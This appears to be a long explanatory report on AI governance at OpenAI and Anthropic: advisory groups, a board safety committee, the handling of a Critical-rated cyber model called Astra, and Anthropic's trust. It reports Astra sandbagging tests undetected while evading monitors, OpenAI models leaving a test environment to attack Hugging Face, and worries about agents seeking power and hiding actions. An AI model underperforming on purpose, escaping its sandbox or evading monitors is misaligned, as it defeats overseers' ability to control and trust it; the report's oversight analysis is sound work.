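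The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI does not track under the Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would far exceed the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold but not meet the Preparedness Framework's. The Preparedness Framework sets out the SAG's detailed procedure, and OpenAI does not explain how far the group must follow it for these smaller harms.

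### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its 2025 framework required.

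By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on that too, and it found and used two undisclosed flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

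OpenAI released the model two days later, with several new safeguards:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Restricted access.** A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that users might have to review actions that the safeguards flagged.
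- **Monitoring.** Automated systems check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task.
- **Tighter security during development.** OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also describes an emergency rule under which the monitors alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On paper, this rule gives the staff on call more power over a training run than the SAG has over a release.

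OpenAI does not mention the SAG in any of the three posts above or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September. It writes "we" throughout. Under the framework, the group should have reviewed the test results, judged whether Astra had reached Critical, assessed the safeguards and sent leadership a recommendation. It may well have done so. In the posts, OpenAI gives its conclusion and much of its evidence, but does not say what the SAG advised, who made the final decision, or whether the overnight conclusion in August came through the fast track.

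The SAG's advice would be especially useful on when OpenAI must halt development of a model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it does not appear to have done so. In the summer, after agents running its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

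Whether this satisfied the rule depends partly on when Astra reached the threshold. If it was 1 September, OpenAI could argue that it had already built the safeguards, and in the same post it explained what protections for a Critical model must cover. If it was 7 August, the continued development needs more explanation. OpenAI had written in the Frontier Governance Framework that it had previously treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The SAG is responsible for overseeing adherence to the Preparedness Framework, so this was a question for the group, but OpenAI's posts do not report an answer from it.

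### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG's members learn about a model mainly from the work of staff, who choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and write the reports. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could have reflected great skill or memorized answers, and it took a new benchmark to help tell which. The SAG can request more evidence, but someone must first notice that the existing evidence is weak.

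Interpreting test results may become harder as models improve. In the safety overview, OpenAI reported that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI had found no sign that Astra was generally less obedient than its predecessor. Still, an advisory group that receives a low score from such a model needs people who can work out whether the score reflects the model's actual ability.

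OpenAI created the Preparedness team to do this sort of work and announced it in an update for the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical side of the framework. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president.

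In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the story. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

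OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story, and The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own.

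As Constantin notes, nobody disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff. The two sides disagree about whether those people still make up a team. The Astra finding is some evidence that the work continued, at least in cybersecurity, because OpenAI produced it about a week after the reported breakup.

It is less clear who now combines the evidence on dangers that span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could bypass the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A cyber specialist and an expert on self-improvement might each see only half of that problem. Jain may connect their findings, or the SAG may do so itself. But SAG members have only the reports and whatever time their other duties allow, so they would find this difficult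 unless staff had already compared the evidence.

### Is advice enough?

The case against an advisory group is that leadership can reject its recommendations, decide before it has finished, or decline to reappoint members when their one-year terms end. Members know this, and if they expect to be overruled, they may ask for a slightly better filter when they really want a delay. The record will then show leadership accepting everything the group recommended.

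There are decent arguments for leaving the decision with one executive. Advisers may speak more freely if their doubts don't automatically stop a launch. A veto might also achieve little while leadership chooses the members, because leadership would have a stronger reason to choose agreeable ones. One executive can also act quickly in an emergency, which is an argument at Anthropic too. But the need for speed only justifies skipping the SAG to restrict a model, and OpenAI also allows leadership to skip it to release one.

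The best reply to the critics is that executives take a risk when they reject written advice. The SAG's reasoning is recorded, employees can request a summary of its recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. A chief executive who released a model over the group's objection would have to explain that choice to the directors, and probably to a court, if the model then caused a disaster. Most executives would think hard before taking that risk, even without a rule requiring them to follow the advice.

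This reply was stronger under the 2023 framework, which required the chair to share the SAG's cases with the board as well as leadership. The current version lets OpenAI limit what employees see if the information is highly sensitive, as it often will be in the most dangerous cases. The board's committee can demand reports from leadership, but OpenAI no longer promises to send directors documents they haven't asked for, and they may not know to ask unless someone tells them about an objection.

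## A board committee that can delay a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a group of directors who oversee how the company develops and releases its models. It can hold back a model that the chief executive has decided to release, and its chair has testified that it has twice formally requested a delay. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

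### Altman's committee, then Kolter's

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board, so it had only advisory power. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also served. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

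Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI, and several of them ran the processes they were reviewing. Including them was defensible because the committee's main task was to improve the company's procedures, which required people who knew those procedures. But this membership was a poor check on Altman, who could help write the recommendations and then vote on them as a director.

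On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair what it now called an independent oversight committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed, though OpenAI did not mention Altman's departure. In *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, Engadget interpreted the change as an attempt to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

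The committee also gained powers. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive regular reports on models before and after launch. It would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launching models. It would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay one until the company had addressed safety concerns. That wording left some doubt about whether the committee could order a delay alone or had to act with the full board, on which Altman still sat.

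### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states, who oversee charities, could have opposed the reorganisation. Both agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of commitments, several of which concern the SSC.

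The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the commitments in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice followed a day later with its announcement, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both documents place the committee in the nonprofit rather than the PBC. This matters because the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission and the public, while the PBC has shareholders who want a return.

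Both states also confirm that the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. For example, if the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree that a model falls below the High threshold and so needs no special safeguards, the committee can still stop the release without having to prove their assessment wrong.

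According to California, the PBC and the nonprofit will also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Delaware's announcement does not use this phrase but calls the committee "a critical decision maker". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, cites both Delaware's underlying statement and California's memorandum for the approval right.

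The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the PBC. Kolter, the chair, may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. Neither state bars the committee's other members from serving on the PBC's board.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. California applies the same rule to SSC members' decisions. The rule is strict but hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early release can nearly always argue that the model will benefit humanity. The nonprofit is also a large shareholder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) put its stake in the company at 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus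 the right to more shares if their value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worries that the prospect of extra shares could bias the committee towards speed.

These commitments are harder to abandon than the rules for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's leadership can rewrite. The nonprofit must notify California before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and the state must receive a copy of the approval contract. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Not For Private Gain argues that because the attorneys general enforce the duties of nonprofit directors, they could also step in if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, though they would first have to find out.

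### Consent or silence?

Descriptions of the committee's power vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it could stop the release of a new product. On LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described the committee's role as "pretty active". In September 2026, Jordan News reported in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) that the committee had "final authority" over releases. The same week, the OpenAI Foundation wrote more vaguely that the committee "provides governance" over safety and security practices across OpenAI.

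| Who described the power | Wording | If taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | "making recommendations" to the board | Advisory power |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | "authority to delay a release" | Power to delay |
| California Attorney General, October 2025 | "effective approval right"; may halt releases | Approval power |
| Delaware Department of Justice, October 2025 | May require safeguards, up to "halting the release" | Power to delay or stop |
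| OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 | "governance over safety and security practices" | Unclear |
| Jordan News, September 2026 | "final authority" | Approval power |

The California memorandum is the main documentary evidence that a release needs the committee's consent. But it also describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI had publicly described that practice as briefings and an authority to delay. The word "effective" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the committee gets the same result as a veto by other means, such as by getting enough warning to object.

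OpenAI has not published the approval contract or the written resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers. These two documents would probably settle the question. The Preparedness Framework does not help, because it predates the restructuring.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee's questions before a "final review" of models had sometimes delayed a release. Questions could cause a delay only if OpenAI was unwilling to launch before the review ended, so the company probably does wait for the committee before a major release, whatever the contract requires. It may not wait before smaller ones, since its 2024 promise of briefings covered only major releases.

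Whether the company needs the committee's consent or only needs it not to object would matter if leadership were in a hurry. Suppose executives brief the committee on Monday about a model due out on Thursday, and the members cannot meet until Friday. The company can launch on time if it only needs the committee not to object, but if it needs consent, it has to postpone the launch or break its contract with the nonprofit. Even a clear breach would be awkward for the nonprofit to act on, because its strongest remedy is to remove the PBC's directors, and most of its own directors also sit on that board and would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

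It is also unclear which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The committee oversees model development as well as release, and an order to pause a training run could reasonably count as a mitigation measure. But halting a release is the only drastic measure either attorney general mentions.

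### What the committee has to do

The committee may question executives, review evaluations, require safeguards and hold back a model, but very little obliges it to do so. Its members must put OpenAI's mission first and, as directors of a nonprofit, act with loyalty and care. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the attorneys general's terms require them to vote on each release, record their reasons or publish anything. If the members failed to examine a dangerous model, a critic would have to show that they had breached their general duties as directors.

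The PBC must brief the committee, keep its chair informed, and give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the PBC and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this provision to get its own evaluators, or engineers to rerun a suspicious test.

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. Without staff, the committee's few part-time members can examine only what the company shows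 them and what they think to ask for.

The 2024 changes made this problem worse in one respect. The original committee included the people who ran OpenAI's safety and preparedness work, and they could tell the others when a test was weak. The current committee is more independent of management but relies on briefings for knowledge that some of its former members had first-hand. OpenAI promised regular contact between the committee and the company's safety and security teams, and the quality of that contact may matter as much as the committee's formal powers.

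### Members, and Paul Christiano's reasons for joining

Kolter still chairs the committee. Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of members since 2024. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all remain, the committee has five members, three of whom also sit on the PBC's board. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not on the PBC's board.

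Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joins Kolter as the committee's second AI researcher. The other members on the 2024 list were a technology executive, a general and a lawyer.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. This matters because OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July it had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards.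 Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's version of this promise. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. Taken literally, that requires someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. The wording may just be imprecise, since the purpose was presumably to have another director with no seat on the company's board.

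In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

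He gave two main reasons for concern. First, if AI systems fully automate AI research, each round of improvements could speed up the next. He thought this could produce more algorithmic progress within six months than the field had made in nearly a decade. Second, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide their actions. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this danger is more than theoretical.

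Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He thought developers could do a lot without waiting for governments, including sharing evidence about risks and slowing development where necessary. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee would currently do badly by that standard because little of its work is visible from outside.

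### The releases it reviewed and delayed

The committee's first known review was of o1. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the committee had examined the criteria for launching the model and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI announced the committee's new membership in the same post, so Altman was probably still a member during the review. The company did not say whether the committee had approved the launch or asked for changes.

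The best evidence of the committee using its power is Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of 12 May 2026, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

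Kolter had an obvious interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was testifying under oath, and his account is specific enough to take seriously. At the time of the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers that objection because it is evidence that a committee of the nonprofit has slowed the business down.

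It is unclear how much the committee slowed the business, because Kolter's quoted remarks do not identify the models, the dates or the committee's concerns. Each delay could have been two days for a missing test or two months over a dangerous ability. The company agreed to both requests for a delay, so they do not show what would happen if it refused. The committee's informal questions may have been at least as useful, since executives who expect difficult questions have a reason to do more tests before they ask for a review.

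Even less is on record about the committee's role with Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for its cyber capabilities. OpenAI wrote on 1 September 2026 that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks, but it did not mention the committee. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the committee had the final say on new models, including Astra. Even if that is true, it does not show whether the committee asked for the delay, approved it or was only told about it. The delay cannot be one of the two formal requests Kolter described, because he testified in May.

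### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effects. A week later, it promised to take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

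All of this came from the company. The committee does not appear to have commented publicly on the attack. 凤凰网 reported on 10 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered questions about his views.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, does not mention the committee, and neither does the company's post eight days earlier explaining why it had paused some training. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but did not say whether the committee would have a role. If the committee demanded the pause or set conditions for ending it, OpenAI missed a good opportunity to show that its oversight was working.

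The committee may also have learned of the problem very late. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of what staff had noticed in May. A warning that did not reach those leaders is unlikely to have reached a committee of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what it told the committee about this and earlier failures, and when.

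An order to halt a release would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack with Redwood Research. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They explained that they were writing to these bodies because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

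OpenAI replied on X the next day, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a significant breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company did not link the dismissals to the attack or to the employees' contact with METR.

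In a social media post that Forlini quotes, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in person that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. In the letter, the three say that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

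Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about a technique that might make Astra harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

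The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues maintain that the company was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a firm general rule about confidential information and still leave staff unsure how it applies to an outside investigator the company invited in. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

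The letter ends with three recommendations:

- **Outside auditors.** OpenAI should keep its promise to embed independent safety auditors in the company, and should not use the dismissals as a reason to restrict METR's access.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI should not go ahead with developments that make its most capable models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety.
- **Open discussion.** OpenAI should publicly support employees who raise concerns, and set clear rules for how they may work with outside safety organisations.

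None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly, but OpenAI did act on the subject of the first recommendation. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that METR and three other organisations were starting work inside the company. Altman had promised this access in September, before the dismissals, so the letter may have made no difference. The three had feared that OpenAI might cut ties with METR, and the announcement shows that it had not.

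The dismissals matter to the SSC even if OpenAI was right about all three employees. The committee relies on staff to tell it when an evaluation is weak or an executive's briefing is too optimistic, and according to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The committee could look into this by interviewing the remaining safety staff without executives present. Its remit covers OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices", which arguably include the rules for working with outside investigators, and the nonprofit is entitled to reasonable access to the PBC's employees. Neither OpenAI nor the committee is known to have said whether the committee has held such interviews.

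## A trust outside management: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of up to five outsiders who elect most of the company's directors. The trustees can replace directors who will not restrain the chief executive, but they do not manage Anthropic and in most cases cannot stop it from releasing a model. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), also gives them a few direct powers, including a veto over a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

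### The trustees

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. In October 2026 it had four. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed them:

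- **Neil Buddy Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- **Richard Fontaine** runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- **Ben Bernanke**, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- **Christopher Stubbs**, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

None of the four has made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair. Stubbs, for example, should be able to spot a weak statistical argument in a Risk Report, but he might not know that a particular test is easy for a model to game.

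Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thought the founders' role could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

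Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave up the trust's fifth seat in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, which could make them less willing to confront management. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar. As of early October, according to loops, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check whether it limits trustees taking jobs at Anthropic.

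Trustees also help the company they oversee. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic announced that he would contribute to its economic research. Shah said at the time that the trust looks for "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" in a trustee, and argued that the institutions built around AI will matter as much as the technology. His remarks don't show what the trustees have told Anthropic about any particular model.

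### Electing and removing directors

The trust's legal power comes from a special class of stock. Anthropic set out five classes in its October 2026 registration statement.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no vote on general stockholder matters | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
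| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that this would rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now elects four of seven. Its current choices are Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell, and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The other directors are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark Capital.

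The board had six directors in October because one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only half of them. loops found that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to hold back a model. The trustees could prevent such a tie by filling the vacant seat.

Even with all four seats filled, the trustees cannot tell the directors they elect how to vote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so every director must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A director the trust elected might think that releasing a risky model strikes the right balance. Trustees who disagreed would have to persuade or replace that director.

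The trustees do not fully control all four seats either. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a check on one "designated" director. If the trustees nominate someone for this seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the matter. In a serious dispute, the trustees could therefore be sure of choosing only three directors. The founders' company elects another three, and employees might decide the seventh seat. This is presumably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.

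Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that nominating committee, which can contest the trust's choice. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has power over its board. This exemption allows Amodei to sit on the committee.

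There is a reasonable case for the employee vote. Without it, three or four trustees with little knowledge of AI could take over one of the most valuable companies in the world, and employees would know better than most people whether the trustees had good reasons. But many employees presumably own shares that would lose value if a new board halted a major release.

OpenAI's experience suggests that employees can decide such a fight even without a formal vote. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his return, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Directors with a specific safety concern might have kept more support, but they would have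 faced the same pressures.

Replacing directors is also a slow way to stop a release. The trustees would need to hear about the plan, agree that it was reckless, remove one or more directors and elect others, who would then have to meet and order the chief executive to stop. The original charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain board actions that might materially affect the business. That notice would help only if the release required board action, and Stokel-Walker quotes Frazier as saying he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

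The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, which gives the trustees a natural way to raise concerns. However, the RSP does not mention the committee or give it the power to delay a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

### The flotation, and who could end the trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before then, common stockholders elected two directors and a group of investors with preferred stock elected a third. Now the founders' company has enough votes to decide all three elections. Outside investors therefore lost formal influence over the board, while the trust kept its four seats.

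If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use this power, their votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the filing. Issuing more Class A shares would not reduce the founders' 50.1%. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers, since a buyer could not replace the whole board at once.

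Critics have long argued that stockholders might be able to get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, raised this concern, and a commenter wondered whether the arrangement was "ineffective by design". For a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and found that amending it to modify the trust required a special stockholder vote. The critic remained concerned but considered the absence of anything worse in the charter "a small positive update".

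The version of the charter that loops read in October 2026 looks more protective. Stockholders could convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. The charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, but loops assumed that the unpublished trust agreement gave a large majority of stockholders some way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic amended the charter again for the flotation, and Stokel-Walker describes the resulting structure as very hard to change without substantial agreement among several parties.

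According to KSL, Anthropic's filing provides for the possibility that the Class T stock goes away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weaker safeguard than the trust, because a purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity is compatible with almost any decision about a model, and it helps mainly if someone is prepared to remove directors who neglect it.

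Going public also changed who is most likely to threaten the trust. As long as the founders vote together, public investors cannot win a general stockholder vote against them, so a hedge fund is unlikely to be able to dissolve the trust on its own. The founders, who are also executives the trust oversees, would be much better placed to try if other stockholders supported them.

### What the RSP adds

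Accounts of the trust's power over individual decisions differ. Popular AI reports that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, states that the trust can stop company decisions. That claim is too broad, but the RSP does give the trust some powers of its own over particular decisions.

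By version 3.0, in February 2026, the policy no longer provided for quarterly reports to the trust from the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or for advance notice of deployments.

Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust three new rights. The trustees can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of external reviewers, and are entitled to regular briefings. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 kept these rights.

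| Matter | The board | The trust |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the RSP | Approves | The board consults it |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Hears after approval | Hears after approval |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Must approve | Must approve |
| Ordering an external review | No stated right | Can request one, and Anthropic must comply |
| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic consults it | Must approve |
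| Reports that staff have broken the policy | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No stated right |

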